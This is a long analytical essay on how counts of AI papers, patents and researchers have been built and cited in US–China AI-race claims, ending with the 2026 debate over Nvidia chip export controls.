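Suppose each country has the same number of patents. Chinese patents make 100 citations, 30 of them to American patents, while American patents make 2,000 citations, 100 of them to Chinese patents. American patents then cite Chinese ones more times than the reverse, as Stanford HAI found. But the relative propensity is 0.43 for China (30 ÷ 70) and 0.05 for the United States (100 ÷ 1,900), so by that measure China depends more on foreign patents. Longer American reference lists could therefore produce both findings, though the studies also use different data.

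Chen and Esposito linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million papers by finding scientific phrases that appeared in both the patents and earlier papers. They did not use citations because those in Chinese patents favour Chinese-language papers. In 2000, Chinese papers accounted for 1% of the links and American papers for 32%. By 2025, the Chinese share had risen to 26% and the American share had fallen to 17%. China was also ahead among AI patents.

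These links don't show which papers the inventors read. If a country publishes more papers, more of the matching phrases will appear in them, so the measure partly reflects China's lead in publication volume. Chen and Esposito's second test is more convincing because it credits each phrase only to the country where it first appeared. Of the phrases in patents from 2025 that were less than about ten years old, China had introduced 46% and the United States 12%. Of the older phrases, the United States had introduced 41% and China 3%. So Chinese inventors can build on new Chinese science while still citing many American patents.

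Even with these corrections, citations are only an indirect measure of value. A later patent may cite an earlier one to show how it differs, and examiners add citations to inventions the applicant had never heard of. Stanford HAI acknowledges that researchers have questioned the link between citations and technological impact. Citations are still useful evidence that patents differ in value, but the 51.9% shouldn't be read as the American share of the value of AI inventions.

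### Subsidies, targets and the reforms since 2021

The main reason to doubt the value of Chinese patents is that the government paid people to apply for them. Shanghai started a subsidy scheme in 1999, and most other provinces followed within a decade. Local governments refunded fees and often paid a bonus for granted patents. The central government also set national targets, including 12 invention patents per 10,000 people by 2020, which gave local officials a reason to keep paying.

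Suppose a patent costs 10,000 yuan to obtain and the company expects to earn 4,000 yuan from it. Without a subsidy, the company won't apply. With a subsidy of 8,000 yuan, it makes a profit of 2,000 yuan by applying, although the invention is no better. The company can profit more by splitting one invention into several applications. Grouping patents into families doesn't necessarily correct for this, because separate first applications can create separate families.

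Dang and Motohashi's 2015 study *Patent statistics: A good indicator for innovation in China?* estimated that subsidies had raised patent counts by more than 30%. It also found that Chinese patent counts still tracked companies' research spending, so they weren't meaningless. If subsidies had inflated China's AI patents by 30% in 2024, removing the excess would lower the total from 97,990 to about 75,000, still nearly five times the American total.

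In January 2021, the Chinese patent office ordered local governments to end all subsidies for patent applications by mid-year. It also told them to cut subsidies for granted patents by at least a quarter each year and to abolish them by 2025. Further rules against applications that don't reflect genuine inventive work took effect in January 2024.

China also changed its national target, aiming in its 2021 to 2025 plan for 12 "high-value" invention patents per 10,000 people. A patent qualifies if it meets any one of several criteria, such as belonging to a strategic industry, having a counterpart abroad or remaining in force for more than ten years. The target could still reward quantity in AI, because a patent in a strategic industry qualifies regardless of its quality.

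The reforms haven't produced an obvious fall in AI patents. Stanford HAI reports that the number granted worldwide rose by 8.2% in 2024, and that China accounted for almost three quarters of the total. This is some evidence that subsidies weren't the main cause of the growth. But many patents granted in 2024 came from applications made while some places still paid bonuses for granted patents, and companies can still use patents to qualify for lower taxes.

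ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, rejects the idea that state incentives explain China's patents. It finds that private companies filed more than half of China's patents in critical technologies, while state-owned companies and government bodies filed only 4%. But private companies could collect subsidies too, so we can't infer why a patent was filed from who filed it. Universities filed another 27%, compared with 3.3% in the United States, and Chinese universities have often rewarded staff for patents.

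Tech Monitor goes too far in the other direction when it concludes that academic publication targets are the main source of China's AI patent volume. It reports that the ten most prolific AI inventors are all Chinese and average fewer than two grants per 100 applications, but ten inventors are too few to support that conclusion about more than 260,000 publications. Their record does show that application counts can include many applications that are never granted.

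Fang and colleagues estimated the value of patents by measuring how much more a company's shares rose around the date of a patent grant than expected from the market's overall movement. In both countries, and in every branch of AI they studied, AI patents were worth more to listed companies than other patents. The average value was lower in China, which they attribute to differences in market size and company valuations.

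They argue that investors wouldn't react this way if the patents existed only to collect subsidies. The result is good evidence that many listed companies' AI patents have commercial value, but investors might also welcome a patent because it brings in a bonus or a tax cut, which raises profits. The method also leaves out universities and unlisted companies, including Huawei, one of the country's largest owners of AI patents.

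Fang and colleagues assessed patents from universities and state-owned companies using citations from private companies, which have little reason to study useless inventions. About 53% of Chinese private companies' AI citations went to patents from universities, research institutes and state-owned companies, and 47% to patents from other private companies. This is strong evidence against the claim that state-sector patents are all worthless, but weaker evidence about the value of a typical one, because patents that nobody uses don't appear among the citations.

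## How counts became evidence of an AI race

Analysts usually publish a count with its counting rule, though often only in a footnote. Officials and journalists who repeat the count tend to give the ranking without the rule, so a claim about papers containing a certain phrase can become a claim about AI as a whole. American officials and newspapers have done this since at least 2016, and Chinese officials and state media have used similar counts.

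### The White House chart of 2016

In October 2016, the Obama White House's National Science and Technology Council published its plan for government-funded AI research, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The plan charted how many journal articles from each country mentioned "deep learning" or "deep neural network", terms for the many-layered networks behind most of the recent progress in AI. Articles mentioning deep learning had increased sixfold between 2013 and 2015, and the United States was "no longer leading the world in publication numbers". The United States had also lost its lead in a second chart, which counted only articles cited at least once.

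According to the footnotes, the council searched Web of Science on 30 August 2016 for "deep learning" or any phrase starting with "deep neural net". The captions describe the results as journal articles, but the footnote to the first chart mentions "any publication". The database also holds conference papers, so it's unclear whether the council counted those too. The footnotes don't explain how it credited papers with authors in several countries.

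A phrase search can also miss important work. The council cited the ResNet preprint as the work in which AI first beat humans at image recognition, yet neither search phrase appears in its title or abstract. Deep learning was also only one part of AI, and the council pointed to important advances in other areas.

Fung (2016) reported the charts for The Washington Post in *China has now eclipsed us in AI research*. The article explained that they covered deep learning and the number of papers, but the headline mentioned neither limit. The headline of a South China Morning Post reprint, *China overtakes US in quantity of AI research*, specified quantity but not deep learning. Its subheading, however, said China was edging ahead "in race to become the top world power in artificial intelligence" and called the quality of the research "striking". The evidence for quality was the second chart,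 which counted papers cited at least once. One citation is a very low standard, and authors can meet it by citing themselves.

Other outlets also put the broad claim in the headline and the counting rule in the text. Futurism's *China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research* limited the claim in its first sentence to articles mentioning two phrases. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *US Playing Catch Up On Artificial Intelligence* announced that America's "Biggest Rival Seizes Top Spot", then described the same article counts. In June 2017, Wired used the count in a piece that New America (2017) lists as *It's too Late to Stop China From Becoming an AI Superpower*. The Atlantic's *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom* was more careful, specifying that the figure covered journal articles on one "particularly hot subset" of AI research.

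### The Allen Institute's forecast

In March 2019, the Allen Institute for AI forecast when China would overtake the United States in highly cited papers. Cady and Etzioni, in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, analysed more than two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018. By their count, China had led in total papers since 2006. The United States had 29% of the most-cited 10% of papers from 2018, and China had 26.5%. Cady and Etzioni fitted straight lines to the previous five years of data and extended them. The lines crossed in early 2020 for the top 10% and in 2025 for the top 1%.

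Their attribution rule relied mainly on web addresses. An institution counted as American if its website ended in .com or .edu. It counted as Chinese if its website ended in .cn or .hk, or if its name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of a list of mostly place names such as Beijing and Wuhan. A paper counted for a country if any of its authors worked at such an institution, and a paper written in simplified Chinese counted for China wherever its authors worked.

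Under this rule, the Allen Institute's papers wouldn't count as American unless they had a co-author elsewhere in the country, because its website ends in .org. Papers from Alibaba, whose website ends in .com, would count as American. So would ResNet, which came from Microsoft Research Asia, if the database had an address for it. But Cady and Etzioni noticed that the lab was missing from their list of top Chinese institutions and suspected a defect in the data. They considered the .com problem small because fewer than 2% of Chinese papers had such an affiliation. Company laboratories may account for a larger share of the top 1% of papers, though, so the problem could be greater there.

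Some news reports soon dropped the forecast's limits too. An AFP report in The Star's *Researchers* (2019) began by describing China as "poised to overtake the United States in artificial intelligence", although it later explained the citation thresholds. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI research quickly catching up to US in this new metric* left out the comparison. It said Chinese researchers were about to "be in the top 50 per cent of most cited papers", which wrongly implied that none had been there before. MIT Technology Review kept the forecast to research papers but linked it to White House plans to cut science funding.

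In November 2019, the forecast reached Congress. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019) quoted it under the heading "Trendlines of Concern", as evidence that American leadership in AI research was shrinking. The quotation starts at "poised to overtake" and omits the words just before it, "If current trends continue". The commission didn't mention the web-address rule or the straight lines.

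### Whether the forecast came true

Nobody can rerun the forecast exactly, because Microsoft shut down the database behind it at the end of 2021. The available evidence supports the forecast's direction better than its dates.

The forecast was that China would pass the United States in the top 10% in 2020. In May 2021, the Allen Institute published a follow-up, listed in a CSET bibliography, titled "China is closing in on the US in AI research", which suggests that the United States was still ahead on at least some measures. Poleg's chart, which uses a different database, shows China ahead by 2022, so the forecast seems to have been right to within about two years.

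The prediction for the top 1% is harder to judge. By Murdick and colleagues' count, China passed the United States in 2018, the year before Cady and Etzioni published their prediction. Yet in Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited papers, the United States still led narrowly in 2024. Papers from 2025 are too new for a fair citation count.

Cady and Etzioni left to later work the question of whether researchers prefer to cite colleagues of their own nationality. Studies of this home bias since then suggest that a forecast based on all citations would make China's overtaking date earlier, because a growing share of the world's citing authors are Chinese.

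### The security commission's final report

In the opening letter of the commission's final report, published in March 2021, the chair and vice chair made the broader claim that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The Washington Times (2021) quotes the report's description of China as "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". That description contains no figure, so a reader can't tell which counts, if any, support it.

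The introduction to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) calls China an AI peer in some areas of research and applications, and adds that China could surpass the United States "within the next decade". The footnote to the first claim cites the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, by Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt. Schmidt, a former head of Google, also chaired the commission.

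The footnote to the second claim cites the Global AI Index by Tortoise, a British news company. According to The Star (2019), the index ranked 54 countries on seven indicators, including research. Tortoise called the United States the "undisputed leader" and expected China to overtake it in five to ten years if China stayed on its current trajectory. The draft kept the forecast but omitted from that sentence the United States' clear lead in the same index.

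In 2019 the commission had at least quoted a claim about papers. With the Tortoise index, readers would have had to find the index's weights to learn how much papers affected the forecast.

### How weights decide a composite ranking

A composite ranking converts several indicators to a common scale and averages them, usually giving some more weight than others. Stanford HAI's Global Vibrancy Tool, for example, combines dozens of indicators, including papers and patents, and lets users change the weights.

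An example using AI Index figures shows how much the overall scores depend on those weights. The leading country on each indicator gets 100 points, and the other country gets points in proportion.

| Indicator or score | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 100 | 41 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 100 | 16 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 60 | 100 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 4 | 100 |
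| Average with equal weights | 66 | 64 |
| Average with double weight for models | 65 | 71 |
| Average with patent citations instead of patents granted | 55 | 85 |

China leads narrowly with equal weights, and the United States leads if models count double. Replacing patents granted with patent citations gives the United States a lead of 30 points. A newspaper could report any of these averages as a ranking of "AI strength", and all of the inputs would be accurate. The averages also reflect every earlier counting choice, such as Stanford HAI's use of the office that first granted a patent.

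Letting users set the weights makes these choices visible to anyone who opens the tool, but headlines will usually report only the default ranking. Schmid avoids a composite in *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, citing research in which common weighting methods produced unstable country rankings. A composite can also hide a useful finding. If a country publishes the best papers in a field but its companies patent very little, an average will place it in the middle and not show that it's failing to turn science into products.

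Schmid instead reports four measures of AI separately, and the United States led on three of them in data up to 2018. This is more informative than a single score, but ranking countries by how many measures they lead gives each measure equal weight, and each measure still involves choices. One is network density, the share of possible pairs of a country's research organisations that have worked together. If every organisation works with three others, the density is 33% in a country with ten organisations and 3% in a country with 100. Network density therefore tends to favour small countries, while another measure, the number of active organisations, favours large ones.

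### Chinese officials and state media

In its national AI plan of July 2017, China's State Council cited the country's second place in the world in international scientific papers and invention patents as a sign of progress, according to the translation by DigiChina (2017), a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. It conceded that China still lagged behind developed countries in areas such as original theory and high-end chips. Nine months earlier, the White House had put China first in a narrower count, of deep-learning papers. Both governments were making a case for more effort at home, and the Chinese plan's stated aims included building a "first-mover advantage".

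The American plans of 2016 may have helped prompt China's strategy. The news article *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* quotes the view that they were "seemingly the impetus" for it. If so, a chart that American officials used to argue for research money appeared in a document that encouraged their main competitor to spend more.

Chinese state media can now report that China ranks first on some measures of AI. When Stanford HAI released its 2026 AI Index, Lynch (2026) wrote for the institute, in one sentence of *Inside the AI Index*, that the United States had more top-tier models and higher-impact patents, while China led in publication volume, citations, patent output and robot installations. Xinhua opened its story with China's four leads and left the American ones until the fifth paragraph.

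Xinhua's statements match Lynch's summary, and an American outlet could have reversed the order just as easily. The counting rules were already missing from Lynch's summary, which gives no shares for papers or patents and doesn't mention whole counting or the office of first grant. Lynch put the comparison under the heading "The Lead Evaporates", which is more dramatic than anything in Xinhua's version. The title of a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), moved away from the idea of a race.

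### Old shares in reports on the new index

At least one outlet appears to have mixed up two editions of the AI Index. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) presents China's shares from the 2025 edition, 69.7% of patents and 23.2% of publications, as findings of the 2026 report. This makes the patent share too low and the publication share too high.

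The Next Web uses the new edition's citation shares but not its publication shares, and the mixture creates a false impression. The article gives China 23.2% of publications and 20.6% of citations, which makes Chinese papers look less cited than the world average. The new edition puts China's publication share at 17.8%, which makes them look more cited than average. Neither comparison is reliable, because papers with no known country attract few citations and so lower countries' publication shares more than their citation shares. Still, the article leaves readers with a criticism of Chinese research that the 2026 figures don't support.

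Some sources avoid this error. Fortune (2026) dates the citation shares to 2024, and CIW used the new patent share. An outdated number is also easier to correct than a missing counting rule, because anyone can look up the newer number.

### Do counts drive the talk of a race?

Better counting rules might calm the debate about an AI race if counts cause people to believe in the race, but they will change little if people already believe in it and use counts as illustrations.

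The order of events in Washington mostly supports the second view. Cady and Etzioni explain that they did their analysis in response to China's 2017 plan, so the ambition preceded the count. Congress created the security commission in 2018, before the Allen Institute made its forecast. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, proposes a framework for assessing American competitiveness. Its opening paragraph already describes a global competition in which countries that fall behind risk losing economic advantages.

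On the day in 2019 when the commission presented its interim report, which included the forecast about Chinese papers, Schmidt told reporters that the "best and most original papers" still came from the West, according to FedScoop's *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’*. The chairman could doubt that China led in research and still support the commission's call for much more spending, so that call didn't depend on the count of papers.

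People have also used such counts to support very different policies. The White House wanted more basic research in 2016, and Cady and Etzioni warned against obstacles to foreign students. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* mentions China's lead in "several aggregate measures of patents and research outputs" before recommending changes to how American schools teach mathematics. It doesn't name the measures, and its argument barely depends on them.

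Counts seem to have had two effects of their own. They attached a date to a general worry, such as 2025 or "within the next decade", and a deadline makes spending look urgent. In China, officials turned patent counts into national targets, and local governments paid for applications. The evidence that counts shaped Chinese patenting is therefore stronger than the evidence that they created the American belief in a race.

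Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China's AI development, accepts the idea of a race only for some purposes. In Stanford HAI's *AI Report* (2021), he agreed that only one country can be ahead in military power, but pointed out that both countries can gain in much of the economy. For example, a Chinese company might sell labelled data to an American company that uses it to build a better system. A ranking by papers or patents can't show these shared gains, because a country can move up only if another moves down.

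### The sceptics and the models that followed

In June 2023, Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao argued in Foreign Affairs that Americans overestimated China. Their essay, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, looked at large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They wrote that Chinese models were well behind American ones, relied heavily on published American research, and would be held back by censorship and limited access to chips. They concluded that fear of China was a poor reason for the United States to avoid regulating AI.

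They were probably right about the gap at the time. The Next Web, citing the AI Index, puts the American lead in May 2023 at 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major tests. The gap then narrowed quickly. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and in March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI.

The 2.7% figure is also cited without the rule used to calculate it. It comes from Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score. But the scale has no natural zero, so if Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the lead would fall to 1.6% although no model had changed. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point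 lead means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small lead, but The Next Web compares the 2.7% with earlier figures of 17.5 to 31.6 points, which are on a different scale.

The newer models seriously weaken the sceptics' forecast that China would struggle to catch up. Some Americans attribute the progress to distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Brookings replies that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers Chinese laboratories publish. It also cites the high numbers of Chinese researchers at conferences such as NeurIPS, "as much as half in 2022". That figure is probably MacroPolo's 47%, which assigns researchers to the country of their first degree and so includes many who worked at American companies and universities.

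Ding's argument about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, has held up better because it never depended on who had the best model. In 2021 Ding described research spending as "just the first part of the pipeline" and wanted analysts to ask who could adapt new methods to hospitals, factories and other uses. Ding has since argued that China looks much weaker on this measure than on papers and patents. A Chinese model matching an American one doesn't refute that claim. The United States can also look weak on diffusion. In Lynch's summary, it ranks 24th in the world for generative AI use, at 28.3% of the population, compared with 61% in Singapore.

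### Were the counts an early warning?

Others think the publication counts were right all along. Five months before R1, ITIF (2024) said it was "only a matter of time" before China matched or surpassed the United States in AI, and its analyst Hodan Omaar called the view of China as a copier "false and outdated". ITIF's *China ‘Closing Gap’ With West In AI* (2024) summarises the evidence, which included more than 234,000 Chinese AI papers from 2017 to 2022, compared with 172,000 American ones, and six times as many Chinese as American patents in generative AI. ITIF acknowledged that American papers were cited more often.

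ITIF's forecast was good, and people who dismissed Chinese research as mere volume were wrong. But the forecast also drew on talent, funding and the quality of Chinese models, so its success doesn't show how well paper counts predict on their own. The counts were also a poor guide to timing, since they put China ahead of the United States in AI papers between eight and 19 years before R1. China took the lead in 2006 according to Cady and Etzioni, in 2013 according to Wired's reading of the White House chart, and in 2017 according to Stanford HAI's 2021 summary.

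The counts were also high for places that didn't catch up. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, Europe and India both published more AI papers than the United States, but neither had a model that rivalled the American leaders as DeepSeek's R1 did. Someone relying on publication volume alone would have expected challenges from Europe and India as well as China.

Highly cited papers were probably a better signal than volume. In 2021, Stanford HAI found that China had passed the United States in its share of citations to AI journal papers, while American conference papers were more numerous and more heavily cited. Michael Sellitto, then the institute's deputy director, saw the journal result as a sign of better quality but called the overall picture "not entirely clear". That was a fair reading of mixed evidence. It came out a week after the security commission called China a peer in many areas.

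## How the figures are used in arguments over export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued against the restrictions by saying that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that China published 70% of last year's AI patents. Both figures resemble real ones, but reports word the first differently, and the rule for counting a researcher as Chinese changes with the wording.

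### What the controls restrict in December 2026

A company needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, decides case by case on applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power. It normally refuses applications for more powerful chips.

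Even for the H200, the seller has to show that the exports won't delay American orders. It can't send China more than half the computing power it has shipped to American customers in the same type of chip. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must keep military users away from them.

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers remote access, because a Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length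 of the numbers it works with. About 570 chips at the upper limit of the H200 rule (21,000 units each) would reach it.

Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule could still change, because the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, wants Congress to add export controls to the annual defence bill.

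The export controls apply to users in China, including Hong Kong, and to companies elsewhere with a Chinese parent. They don't stop a doctoral student from Shanghai from using Nvidia chips at Stanford, but they can affect a researcher in Singapore whose employer is based in Beijing. To estimate how many researchers the controls affect, an analyst would therefore have to count them by employer and place of work rather than by where they earned their first degree.

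### "Chinese" or "in China"

In May 2025, Huang told reporters in Taipei that "China has 50% of the world's AI researchers", according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025). This could mean that half of the world's AI researchers come from China or that half work there. Five months later, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) reported Huang saying that about half of them "are in China". The later wording is the reporter's, so the change may not have been Huang's.

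The studies of authors at the NeurIPS conference give quite different answers for the two readings.

| Reading of the claim | Matching count | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are Chinese | First degree in China | 46–47% | 51–57% |
| Half are in China | Working in China | 27–28% | 37–41% |

MacroPolo's study of the 2022 conference was the latest of these when Huang spoke in Taipei, so its 47% figure is the most likely source of his claim. "Half are Chinese" is roughly right if "Chinese" means educated in China and "researchers" means people with a paper at one selective conference. "Half are in China" is wrong, because the share was below half in the same data and still below half three years later.

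Digital Science's broader count comes closer to supporting the claim that half of the world's AI researchers are "in China". It puts 51,000 active researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, so China would have half of the world's total if the remaining countries together had 37,000. That is plausible, given China's large share of the papers in the same database. But the estimate appeared after Huang's remarks and includes many students.

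### The 70% of patents

The 70% probably comes from the 2025 AI Index, in which the Chinese patent office accounted for 69.7% of AI patents granted in 2023. If so, "last year" is out of date, because that edition appeared two years later. The figure for 2024 is 74.2%, so the mistake makes China's share look slightly too small.

"Published by China" could mean patents from China's patent office or from Chinese inventors, but China's share is about the same either way. "Published" could refer to applications, which patent offices also publish, but the close match with 69.7% makes granted patents more likely.

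Huang's patent figure is therefore safer than the claim about researchers in China, but it's less useful in an argument about chips. AI patents cover inventions such as image recognition and fault detection in power lines, so a company can own thousands of them without being able to manufacture a fast processor. Showing that Chinese companies can manage without Nvidia requires figures for how well Chinese chips perform and how many of them China's factories can make.

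### Nvidia's case against the controls

The two *Fortune* reports by Dyos and Ma contain most of Huang's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. About half of the world's AI researchers are in China.
2. They will go on doing AI research with or without Nvidia's chips.
3. If they can't get enough Nvidia chips, they will use Chinese ones.
4. The United States is better off when the world builds AI on American technology.
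5. So the United States should let Nvidia sell more chips in China.

Changing the counting rule makes the argument less dramatic but doesn't refute it, because only the claim about numbers needs a count, and a rough one is enough. If China had 28% or 41% of the researchers instead of half, it would still have one of the world's two largest groups, and Nvidia would still lose a lot of potential users.

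Counting by first degree exaggerates how many researchers export controls could affect. In The Economist's figures for 2025, 51% of NeurIPS authors had a first degree from China, but only about 35% had one and also worked there. The other 16% worked outside China, and most of them could presumably use American chips whatever Washington decided about sales to Chinese companies.

NeurIPS authors may also be the wrong people to count. Huang argues that programmers who get used to one company's chips write software for them, which makes those chips more attractive to other programmers. This effect depends on everyone who builds AI systems, including the many engineers who never publish a paper.

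Huang's figures for Nvidia's market share are more relevant. Dyos reports that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% since President Biden took office. By October 2025, Huang put it at zero. These figures suggest that a supplier can lose Chinese customers quickly, but they come from a company with a strong interest in the outcome, which had taken a $5.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell to China without a licence.

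American rules weren't the only reason for the fall. Ma mentions reports that Chinese regulators told technology companies not to buy the Nvidia chips designed to comply with American limits. If the Chinese government wants its companies to use Chinese chips, lifting the controls may not bring the customers back. Huang argues that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to catch up. He is probably partly right, but China's national AI plan had already identified high-end chips as a weakness in 2017, five years before the first of these controls.

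Another difficulty with Huang's argument is that Chinese researchers will want Nvidia's chips only if they are better than Chinese ones. If they are better, withholding them should slow Chinese AI down, which is the purpose of the controls. Huang's case therefore depends on time. The controls might hold China back for a few years and still be a mistake if they created a Chinese chip industry that later took Nvidia's customers around the world. Counts of researchers and patents don't help much in estimating how long that would take.

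### The Senate hearing of 3 December 2026

*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the written testimony for the Senate Banking Committee, cites neither figure. It instead sets out three principles: the United States benefits when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology, Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, and open models matter for American innovation.

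The first principle is nearly the same as the fourth step in Huang's earlier argument, but Huang no longer introduces it with the number of researchers in China. Huang could evidently make the case without that figure.

Senators also wanted to know whether Nvidia's customers, in particular the Singapore-based buyer Megaspeed, had passed chips to China illegally. Huang's exchange with Senator Chris Van Hollen, as transcribed in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), deals entirely with Megaspeed, its affiliates and Huang's relations with President Trump, and contains neither statistic.

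At the hearing, Huang admitted to Scott that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. Scott also referred to reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. It is therefore unclear how much the developers of strong Chinese models achieved without American hardware. This weakens claims that such models prove the controls pointless or show what China can do on its own.

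### What chip controls leave out

Zegart and Johnston, whose Hoover Institution study traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers, drew a more limited conclusion than Huang. They argued that China's ability to train and keep its own talent is a challenge that the United States can't meet with chip controls alone.

One argument against relying only on chip controls starts from the finding that a Chinese company built a leading model mostly with people trained in China. Skilled people are as necessary as chips, and restricting chips does not stop Chinese universities from training more of these people. Chip controls alone would therefore leave one of China's main strengths untouched.

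Problems with the Hoover data barely weaken this argument, because DeepSeek would have many staff trained in China even on the lowest estimate. Data on one company can't establish how common this is in China, but the NeurIPS studies suggest a similar pattern.

The argument is about chip controls "alone", so someone who accepts it can still want stricter controls, provided the government also does more to educate Americans and attract foreign researchers. It would be a mistake to cite the study as evidence that the controls have failed, because comparing the careers of DeepSeek's staff can't show what the company could have done with more chips.

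### The same lead as a reason for tighter controls

China's lead in papers or patents can also serve as an argument for restricting chips more tightly:

1. China leads the world in AI research, so it has the people and ideas to build the best models.
2. It is short of computing power.
3. Computing power has a large effect on how good a model is.
4. The United States and its allies can keep enough chips away from China to make a difference.
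5. The security benefit is greater than the lost sales and the help to Chinese chipmakers.
6. So the United States should tighten the controls.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had quoted the Allen Institute's forecast in 2019, came close to this position. Its 2021 final report recommended tighter export controls on the equipment for making advanced chips. The count of papers contributed to the general alarm, but the commission tied this recommendation to a goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

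In late 2026, prominent supporters of the controls made their case without citing counts of papers, patents or researchers. Scott said in his opening statement that there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that advanced chips must not reach China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren argued that Americans of both parties oppose letting China's military use American AI technology against the United States.

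John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The committee had counted thousands of joint papers to argue for limits on research collaboration, but its statement on chips contains no such figures. David Feith, a former State Department official now at the Hudson Institute, similarly presented export controls as a way to preserve American advantages in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026).

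Moolenaar and Feith both base their case for export controls on an American lead, while the argument from publication and patent counts bases it on a Chinese one. Controls would protect the United States' position if it is ahead, or slow China down if it is not. Since controls seem justified whichever country leads, the counts add little support for them.

The claim that China leads in AI research depends on the counting rule, since some rules put the United States first. The argument for tighter export controls requires only the weaker claim that China has enough good researchers to make effective use of more chips, which holds under every counting rule with recent figures.

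### Whether research can replace chips

The disputed part of both arguments is how research and computing power affect each other. Developers train a model by having chips adjust its internal settings over a vast number of calculations. More chips allow a larger model, more training data and more experiments, and the developers also need chips to run the finished model for its users. Better methods can achieve the same result with fewer calculations. As a simplification:

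effective computing power = chips × efficiency of the methods

Suppose China has 50 units of chips and its researchers have made training twice as efficient, while the United States has 100 units and uses ordinary methods. Both countries have an effective computing power of 100 units. An opponent of the controls can point out that research has made up for the missing chips.

A supporter of the controls can use the same example. If the controls are the reason China has 50 units instead of 100, they have cut its effective computing power from 200 to 100. With ordinary methods, the cut would have been only from 100 to 50. Strong research helps China keep up under the controls, but it also increases what China loses because of them.

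Publication counts are a particularly poor way to settle this, because other countries can read the papers. If American companies adopt the more efficient method, their effective computing power rises to 200 and China is behind again. A company's secret methods could give it a lasting advantage, but they don't appear in a count of papers. Governments find chips easier to control than ideas, partly because a chip can be in only one data centre at a time.

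DeepSeek's R1 model is evidence that Chinese developers can get close to the best American models despite the controls. It isn't a clean test of the formula, because developers may have had American chips bought before the rules took effect, weaker chips sold legally, or smuggled chips. A better test would compare models by the computing power used to build them, but companies increasingly keep that information secret.

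### The official reasons for the rules

The Commerce Department's own explanations for its chip rules have focused on computing power and its military uses. The law firm Thompson Hine (2022) summarised the reasons for the first rule, and another firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, did the same for the rules of October 2023 and January 2025.

| Rule | Main change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | China's rapid progress in supercomputers, which have military uses |
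| October 2023 | Broader controls on chips and equipment | Closing loopholes and restricting chips critical for military advantage |
| January 2025, never enforced | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips | Keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accept safeguards |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Maintaining American technological superiority and leadership in AI |
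| November 2026 | Controls on remote access and on five more countries | Denying China computing power for AI that could help with weapons, spying and cyberattacks |

None of these reasons depends on how many papers, patents or researchers China has. The January 2026 rule contains no such count. Its numbers cover chips' processing performance and memory bandwidth, and how many chips the seller has shipped to American customers.

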